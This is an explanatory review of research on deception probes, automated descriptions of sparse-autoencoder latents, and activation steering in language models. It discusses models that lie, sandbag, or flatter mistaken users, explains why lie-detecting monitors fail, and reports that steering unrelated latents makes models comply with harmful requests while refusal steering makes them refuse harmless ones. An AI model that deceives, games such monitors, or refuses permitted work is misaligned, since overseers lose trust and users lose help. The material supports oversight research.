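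von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated several of these correlates. They told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a broad definition, since a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be deceiving anybody.

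They tested eight existing probes in two ways. At first, each false answer followed its character prompt and each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone gave the label away. They then placed both answers after the character prompt. A third test set paired a correct answer that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that obeyed it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these, where a higher AUROC means that the probe more often ranks the true answer as the more honest one:

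| Training examples for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
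| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-trained probe looks useful when the two answers have different prompts, but it does worse than guessing when they share one. The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt still works in that test because the prompt never predicted the label in its training data. But it scores lowest of these probes on the formatting examples. Pairing the replies removed the prompt as a correlate of the label but left another, whether the answer obeys the instructions.

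The last row is a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to avoid this. Some of its training questions came with an order to give the wrong answer, so obeying meant saying something false. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break the link between obeying and telling the truth. Its 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data included no such characters. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. These tests probably don't cover every correlate.

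### Why do the probes transfer badly?

Researchers disagree about the cause. The training examples may be too narrow. Deception may come in several kinds that need separate probes. Or the model may not represent deception as a single direction, in which case no linear probe could detect all of it.

Kumar's best-known result supports the view that the data are too narrow, but most of the improvement it reports came with a change of layer. He added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested the new probe on four other styles. The average AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter model was 0.983, compared with 0.485 in the earlier test. At the new probe's layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921, so the added styles account for a gain of only about 0.06. All the new examples also came from honest and deceptive instructions, and Kumar thinks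 the probe may have learned a more robust way to recognise a deceptive prompt.

Natarajan and colleagues argue for separate probes for different kinds of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and telling half-truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. On one dataset, where models are pressured to deny facts they know, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

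The researchers chose the probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.797 is optimistic. When they wrote new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for its own kind in only 8 of 16 cases, though it beat the standard probe in 12. Matched probes also scored well below probes trained directly on the test datasets, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although some of that score may come from correlates specific to each dataset.

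A more complicated classifier doesn't seem to close such gaps. Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.13 on the false denials of hazardous knowledge, and a version that also used interactions between pairs of activation entries scored 0.12. On another model, probes trained on SAE latents did about as well as those trained on the full activations.

Kumar also claims to have ruled out a single deception direction. Probes that used only the direction along which the activations varied most had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, and probes that used five such directions reached at least 0.90. But a linear probe that combines five directions, or all of them, still computes one weighted sum, so it measures activations along a single direction. His ordinary linear probes, which also work this way, were almost perfect on their own dataset. The experiment therefore shows only that deception does not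 lie along the direction of greatest variation.

His transfer results are better evidence that different datasets require different directions. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining probes at the layer that suited the target dataset did not help on average. But the same kind of probe scored 0.753 on the 12-billion-parameter model, so the pattern was uneven.

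Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. But nearly all of them failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the instruction asked for dishonest statements, so the user expected a false statement. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. There is therefore a direction that covers all these cases, but training a probe on narrow data doesn't find it.

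The joint probe's direction may not work on a kind of lie missing from its training data, because activations in this model have 8,192 entries, which gives a linear probe a lot of room to fit every dataset it was trained on. The combined evidence still counts against the explanation that no single direction can cover several kinds of deception. The other two explanations can both be true, because training data can be narrow by leaving out some kinds of deception.

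Later training can also move the relevant directions. Probes trained on types of factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on this kind of flattery in the base version of Llama 70B, before post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer can't assume that a probe's training data will remain adequate after the model changes.

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict transfer between two datasets very accurately from the directions of their probes, w₁ and w₂, using

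w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Algebraically, the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It makes sense that a probe works when its scores closely track those of a probe trained for the task. The formula is less useful as a warning, because computing it requires a probe that already works on the new data.

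### Looking for directions that transfer

If the activations contain a direction that transfers, a developer might find it by limiting which parts of the activations the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play deception by Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They described the activations by their 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They then searched for a small set of these components on which a probe trained only on role-play would also work in other settings.

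| Components the probe could use | False reports about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All information in the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen using labelled examples from the target task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The search selected 8 to 15 components. The components that mattered most to the original probe were poor choices, which fits the worked example, where the spurious correlate has twice the weight of the target. But the search used labels from the new task, and a developer who had those labels could train on them directly.

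For the last row, a language model read the training examples at either end of each component, described the contrast and judged whether it would generalise. This method used no labels from the target task. It closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen components while the model was running, so they can't say whether the model uses them.

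In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions along which the averages differed. Probes that used only the activations' positions along these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes that used the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they had been trained on. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

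Since the honest characters were also role-play, a general role-play register should mostly cancel out of the differences. That would remove the correlate in the worked example but not the problem with the Boeing spokesperson, a character who normally shades the truth but gives an honest answer. A probe built from characters might respond to the character rather than to the honesty of the answer.

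A probe's success on new data is convincing evidence that it detects its target only if the new data break the suspected correlation between the target and something else. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about only 12 geography facts perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. The lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lies. Testing the probe on lies elicited in a different way would be more informative than testing it on a fourth subject.

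### What would a correction push on?

These studies measured detection, and their few interventions were steering tests. No experiment described here trained a model to lower its probe's score, so the effects in the right-hand column are inferences from what each probe responds to.

| Probe | What its score appears to follow | Likely effect of correcting with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and dishonest instructions | The kind of prompt | Truthful answers to such prompts look bad, and unprompted lies may pass |
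| Trained in one neutral style | Cues that a style instruction can override | The model's tone changes more than its honesty |
| Trained where true answers are also obedient | Whether the answer obeys | False but obedient answers gain an advantage |
| Trained only on ally trials | The answer the situation calls for | Lies to rivals look truthful |
| Trained on factual statements | Factual falsehood | Agreement with mistaken users mostly remains |

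The instruction-trained probe follows obedience, so it could be especially harmful to a developer trying to reduce false agreement. Its AUROC on the formatting examples was 0.170. If the developer used it to choose between a random correct answer and a random wrong one from that set, it would choose the wrong one 83% of the time. The examples are artificial, but a user who asks for agreement creates the same conflict between obeying and telling the truth.

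Editing the activations would also work poorly in the worked example. With a cosine of 0.45, removing the probe's direction leaves 80% of the deception component in place, by the same calculation as before. Removing even a much better direction may not be enough. Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truth well across all their domains, so removing any one would leave truth readable from the other four.

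Retraining the probe after a correction can hide a change in the model or create the appearance of one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the ally-and-rival game with 14 different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and kept the model's weights the same. When he trained a new probe on ally trials for each prompt, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he used one probe for all 14, trained on yet another prompt, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same activations, though both classified the ally trials perfectly. A developer who saw only the new probe's score could conclude that the model had begun to hide the truth, and try to correct the model for a change in the probe.

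## What happens when a feature is given the wrong description?

Unlike probes, SAE latents come without labels, and there can be millions of them, so developers usually have a language model describe them. A description can be wrong about which texts activate a latent. Even when it is right about the texts, it can mislead developers about what will happen when they turn the latent up or down.

### How language models write and score descriptions

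Bills and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAEs. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text (ten million tokens in their case) and record where each latent is active.
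2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. One latent was active on "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and the description mentioned words for a return or reversal.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well it can predict the latent's activity on other passages.

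For the last step, scoring the description, Bills and colleagues introduced simulation. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

| Score | The scorer's task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is at each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activity |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent anywhere | How often the decisions are right |
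| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | How often the decisions are right |

A description that names the right word but omits the context the word must appear in can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When people rated 81 of the descriptions, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

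Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a language model designed to have few active neurons scored 0.866 on a version of detection, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary small model and 0.5 for guessing. For each neuron, the scorer saw ten passages that activated it and ten that didn't. The researchers sampled the activating passages in proportion to activation strength, so most of them activated the neuron strongly.

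A test with equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate a latent is much easier than predicting activations in ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE latent activates on less than 0.01% of passages. Suppose a description lets the scorer classify 95% of both kinds of passage correctly. If one passage in 10,000 activates the latent, the scorer would predict more than 500 false activations for every real one it found.

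### Four kinds of error

A description is too broad if it covers texts that don't activate the latent. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

A description is too narrow if texts it doesn't cover also activate the latent. The same neuron was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, and a neuron described as "color-related words" was active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. So a description can be both too broad and too narrow.

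Some descriptions are true only of the strongest activations. Suppose a latent is very active on insults and weakly active on any blunt disagreement. A language model given only the strongest examples will probably describe the latent as "insults". If a developer suppresses the latent to make an assistant more polite, the assistant may also become less likely to tell users that they are wrong.

Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ways of choosing the 40 passages. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were concise and specific, but the scorer did worse with them on weaker activations. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included those with the strongest activations.

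Sampling from the whole range can instead make the description too broad to be useful. One latent in the first layer of a model received the description "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any sentence. The description still scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

A description that correctly identifies what activates a latent can still be wrong about how the latent affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a latent that responds to sentences about business and financial competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. The latent seems to promote the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain the difference. A developer who knew only what activates it might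 amplify it to get more business writing and get writing about war instead.

Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Huang and colleagues ask whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions generated by Bills and colleagues' method contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what the description covers.

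### How accurate are the best-scoring descriptions?

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, then recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the description.

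On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted its description. The descriptions do carry information, since their F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions and neurons were paired at random. But a correction that relied on them would be inaccurate. Suppose a latent described as "agrees with a false claim" had the same error rates, and a developer deleted the 100 training answers that activated it. Only 50 of the deleted answers would agree with a false claim, and about 28 others that did would remain in the data because they did not activate the latent.

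These descriptions could score well because simulation used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all fit the description because they contain "2000". Only a random passage containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Within the sample of 300, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All the scores were above 0.8, so this correlation is weak evidence on whether low-scoring descriptions are worse.

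A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a latent matches anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents' descriptions scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can learn latents for particular words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomised models as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

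### What activates a latent and what it does

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores measure how well a description predicts a latent's activity. Steering depends on the latent's effect on the model's output, which these scores don't measure.

Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects by transferring their activity from one prompt to another. For example, if a neuron represents the year, transferring its activity from "The year after 2000 is" to "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They tested groups of neurons this way on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about the same effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by their measured activity on the relevant words had a much larger effect.

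This was a hard test for the descriptions, because neurons in GPT-2 XL often respond to several unrelated things and hundreds of them may share a task. SAE latents should be easier to describe, but they show a similar mismatch. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To evaluate descriptions of effects, they introduced an intervention score:

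S = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

Here *p* is the probability that the scorer gives the description after reading the text. The score is high if text written under steering makes the description much more likely than ordinary text does. Across latents, this score was slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores for descriptions of what activates them, so latents with hard-to-describe triggers tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

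Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of information for writing a description:

- the texts that activate the latent most strongly;
- the words that the latent's direction promotes when they multiply it by the model's output matrix, which converts activations into scores for words;
- the words whose scores change most when they amplify the latent.

The descriptions were tested in two ways. In the trigger test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the effect test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the latent was amplified and two written while other latents were amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

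Descriptions based on activating texts did better on triggers, and the other two kinds did better on effects, often by large margins of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining all three sources did better on both tests than any one source. Even with the best descriptions, though, the judge recognised the effects of only about 66% of latents in the residual stream and 45–50% of those in the outputs of another part of each layer.

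Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions of each of 100 latents, one based on the texts that activate the latent and the other on the words it promotes. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they described different parts of one idea, such as business competition and war, and for another 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader concept. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. These figures probably understate the mismatch in SAEs as a whole, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

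### Choosing latents by their effect

If the problem is that developers choose latents by what activates them, choosing by effect should make steering work better. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on Gemma 2. They first listed the 20 words that each latent's direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating words that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the promoted words after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They computed

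P = (1 − r / |V|) p

for the highest-ranked promoted word, where *r* is its rank among all possible next words, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the word's probability. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without.

A latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its promoted words were forms of "hair", and amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair. High input scores were typical of the early layers, and high output scores were typical of the late ones. Few latents had both, and those that did could still have odd effects. For example, one whose top promoted word was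 "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and repeated part of AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the benchmark combines the three. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
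|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues' repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right against the original benchmark. Against their own unfiltered repeat, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also removes latents for concepts that steer badly, so the average covers an easier set of concepts. A developer who needs to change a particular behaviour can't skip it just because its latent failed the test. Still, the results suggest that poor latent selection partly explains why SAEs scored badly on the benchmark.

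In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with better descriptions are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE a detection-style score for its descriptions and a score for steering. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so of two randomly chosen SAEs, the one with the better description score was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

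Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next word. Average steering scores more than doubled on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. The new scores were also 13–41% higher than those from Arad and colleagues' method. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents and kept the best for each SAE.

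After this selection, the correlation between description scores and steering scores fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that description scores are a poor basis for choosing an SAE for steering. The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-described latents within one SAE steer better.

### From a wrong description to a wrong correction

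Goodfire proposes giving descriptions a more direct role in training. Its example is a model that learns from mathematics written in pirate speech. Ordinary training would improve its mathematics and also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, the developer estimates how much the training update involves each latent. For latent *i*, the estimate is the average over tokens of

zᵢ (g · dᵢ)

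where zᵢ is the latent's activity, dᵢ is its direction and *g* is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in the activation. The developer then uses the automated descriptions to find the pirate latents and prevents the model from learning those parts of the update, or even reverses them. Simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, according to Goodfire, because the model finds another way to express the concept. Goodfire says other algorithms can do it, and suggests that a language model following written principles could make such choices for every training example.

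Wrong descriptions could cause errors even if the algorithm does exactly what the developer asks. Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning a pirate style, and ten latents carry equal shares of that style, but the descriptions of three mention only "ships", "exclamations" and "dropped letters". Blocking every latent with "pirate" in its description leaves 30% of the style in the update. If another latent is described as "pirate speech" but promotes informal language in general, blocking it also stops the model from learning to write informally. The same descriptions apply to every training example, so these errors add up instead of averaging out. Goodfire calls the pirate case a toy example and reports no measured result for it.

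A latent can also track a setting without controlling the behaviour the setting is meant to produce. Suppose a developer trains a model to read a personality score from its system prompt, so that "neuroticism 0.9" leads to anxious answers. A latent that responds to high numbers would rise and fall with the score, and might well be described as "neuroticism". But amplifying it could leave the answers unchanged if other latents convert the number into an anxious tone. Suppressing it where the number appears might block the setting, but wouldn't calm an assistant that had become anxious for another reason.

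Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two ways of finding latents that cause a behaviour. Their first case, at OpenAI, was a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved much more broadly, a pattern called emergent misalignment. One method chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. The other used attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

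δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here *a* is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on that answer. The first factor measures how much moving along the latent's direction makes the answer more likely, and the second measures how far the activation is from its average along that direction. A latent 5 units above its average gets an attribution of zero if moving along its direction has no effect on the answer. A latent 1 unit above its average gets 0.3 if each unit lowers the loss by 0.3. Attribution therefore ranks the second latent above the first, whereas selection by activity would do the reverse.

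Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers that the misaligned model had given to the same prompts, and chose the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the good and bad answers. They then suppressed each latent in the misaligned model or amplified it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the amount of misbehaviour than of those chosen by comparing two models, and the average change was larger. The result was the same with 148 pairs of answers from a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Because the two methods used different data as well as different formulas, the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from attribution itself.

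The same latent had the highest attribution in both cases. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent either method had selected. GPT-5 described it as "long-form political argumentation", along with emotional public commentary, based on the texts that activate it most. Based on the answers it produces under steering, GPT-5 called it "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". A developer searching descriptions of activating texts for "misalignment" or "flattery" would miss it. If they used its activity to filter training data, they might delete political essays, but steering with it could affect both kinds of misbehaviour.

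### Which checks help?

Whether a description is good enough depends on the correction it is used for. A developer who filters data needs to know what activates the latent, even weakly, while one who steers the model needs to know how the latent affects its answers.

Counterexamples can show that a description is wrong. To check whether it is too broad, the developer can generate many texts that fit it and look for ones that don't activate the latent. To check whether it is too narrow, they can inspect texts from the whole range of activation strengths and look for ones that don't fit the description. How well this works depends on how common the exceptions are. If a "days of the week" latent doesn't activate on one of the seven days, 20 randomly chosen examples will include that day about 95% of the time. If it doesn't activate on one word in 1,000, as can happen with feature absorption,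 20 examples will include the exception only about 2% of the time.

Describing a latent's outputs takes little compute, because a single matrix multiplication gives the words that the latent promotes. These descriptions can also help researchers find texts that activate apparently dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used promoted words to write prompts for latents that had never been active in a public collection of texts, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one word, so the latents may matter little in ordinary use.

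Output descriptions work best for latents that promote characteristic words, such as "hair". Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that they may fail for properties that words don't naturally express, such as a token's position. Deception could also be difficult to describe this way. A model can write "The tests passed" whether or not they did, so the words a latent promotes may not show whether it makes the model dishonest.

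The most direct check is to change the latent and see how the model's answers change. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a simple version, in which researchers ranked latents by how much more often they were active on task prompts than on neutral ones, kept the top 300, and discarded any that barely changed the next-word probabilities when amplified. Even so, up to 46% of the latents in one late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model didn't reach the target effect at the highest strength they tested.

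This check and the one from Wang and colleagues measure the size of the effect, not whether it matches the description. A latent for pirate speech that was wrongly described as "politeness" would pass both. Labelled examples of the target behaviour can help show whether the effect matches. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to steer, and that latents whose directions closely match a probe's tend to be similarly effective. Comparing latents with a probe helps only if the probe has learned the right target.

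Most of these tests amplify a latent, whereas corrections often suppress one. Amplification can show that a latent is able to produce a behaviour, but not that it caused the behaviour the developer has seen. Suppressing the latent on prompts where the model misbehaves is a better test, especially if the developer also suppresses random latents for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this for 200 candidates, which they chose by attribution because their SAEs typically have about two million latents, too many to test one by one. Attribution takes much less computation, but it assumes that a latent's effect is proportional to its activity. If the effect levels off at high activity, attribution can give a latent a score near zero even though removing it completely would change the answer, and the latent may never be tested by steering.

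## What else changes when a feature is turned up or down?

Turning a latent up or down can change a model's answers as intended but also change answers the developer wanted to leave alone. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the target property) from specificity (whether it changes only that property). A steered model can fail on specificity by losing unrelated abilities, complying with harmful requests it used to refuse, or becoming easier to trick.

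### Why one edit spreads

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, estimates how a steering step αd, added to the activation *x*, affects a latent *j* in a later layer. If gⱼ is the gradient of that latent's activity with respect to *x*, a small step changes the activity by about

α (gⱼ · d)

The change is zero only if gⱼ and *d* are at right angles, and many directions overlap a little. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.1, a step of 50 along *d* raises the other latent's pre-activation by about 5, which may be enough to activate it.

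The gradient depends on *x* because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 3, and then outputs the excess. Adding 1 to the sum does nothing if the sum was 1, but raises the output from 0 to 0.8 if the sum was 2.8. The same edit can therefore have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that earlier studies sometimes found the opposite of the intended effect.

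Large steps also weaken features other than the one being edited, because most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the step is as long as *x* and at right angles to it, the sum is √2 times as long as *x*, so rescaling shrinks everything *x* contained to 71% of its former size. A step in the same direction but twice as long as *x* shrinks it to 45%. Later layers also receive activations unlike those in training.

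Steering steps of the same length can do different amounts of damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), researchers applied a large negative step of nearly constant length along several sets of three unrelated latents. In four of these sets, the share of outputs that broke down ranged from 8% to 54%. The layer also matters, because late layers tend to need stronger steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, 46% of latents missed the target effect at layer 36, compared with 2.7% at layer 20.

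### Turning up refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which latents were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then amplified the candidates to see which ones increased refusals of other harmful requests. Latent 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect. They clamped it to 10 or 12 and compared the results with a system prompt about safety:

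| | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of multi-message attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |

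Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the share of harmful requests stopped by another 5 percentage points, but it lowered the score on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, by 23 points and the score on GSM8K by 34. The safety prompt left both scores almost unchanged. It stopped fewer harmful requests made in a single message than steering did, but slightly more of the attacks that build up over several messages.

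The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the other options. Scores fell in every category of questions, including mathematics. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain the drop, because the researchers had added it back.

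Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying one for refusal, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The trade-off between refusal and accuracy also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Weaker steering can do less damage. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tested 29 latents related to social bias and reported mixed results, with a "sweet spot" of moderate strengths at which steering worked. However, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that steering substantially reduced performance even when it controlled the target behaviour. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, many papers on steering either don't measure such losses or use measures that understate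 them.

The losses aren't always large. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes steering five families of models away from biases triggered by cues in the prompt. With the cues removed, the steered models answered 94–98% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% when researchers steered them along a random direction at the same strength. But the reduction in bias was also modest, and the test used the same questions without their cues, so it provides little evidence about unrelated abilities.

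### Turning up something harmless

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite side effect, in which steering unrelated to safety weakens refusals. They used 100 harmful requests that all their models refused without steering. Adding random directions to the activations raised the compliance rate from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and the request.

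Interpretable directions were no safer than random ones. Averaged over 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied about 4.6% of the time under random directions and at a similar rate under 1,000 SAE latents, although the two tests used different layers. Of those latents, 668 led the model to comply with at least five requests. The latents with the largest effect represented harmless concepts, such as modal verbs ("can", "should").

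Korznikov and colleagues found cosine similarities near zero between the harmful latents and a known refusal direction, so overlap with refusal doesn't seem to be the cause. They suggest that steering disrupts the nonlinear processing that leads to a refusal. Rescaling may contribute, since the shrinking it causes would weaken whatever the model uses to recognise a harmful request.

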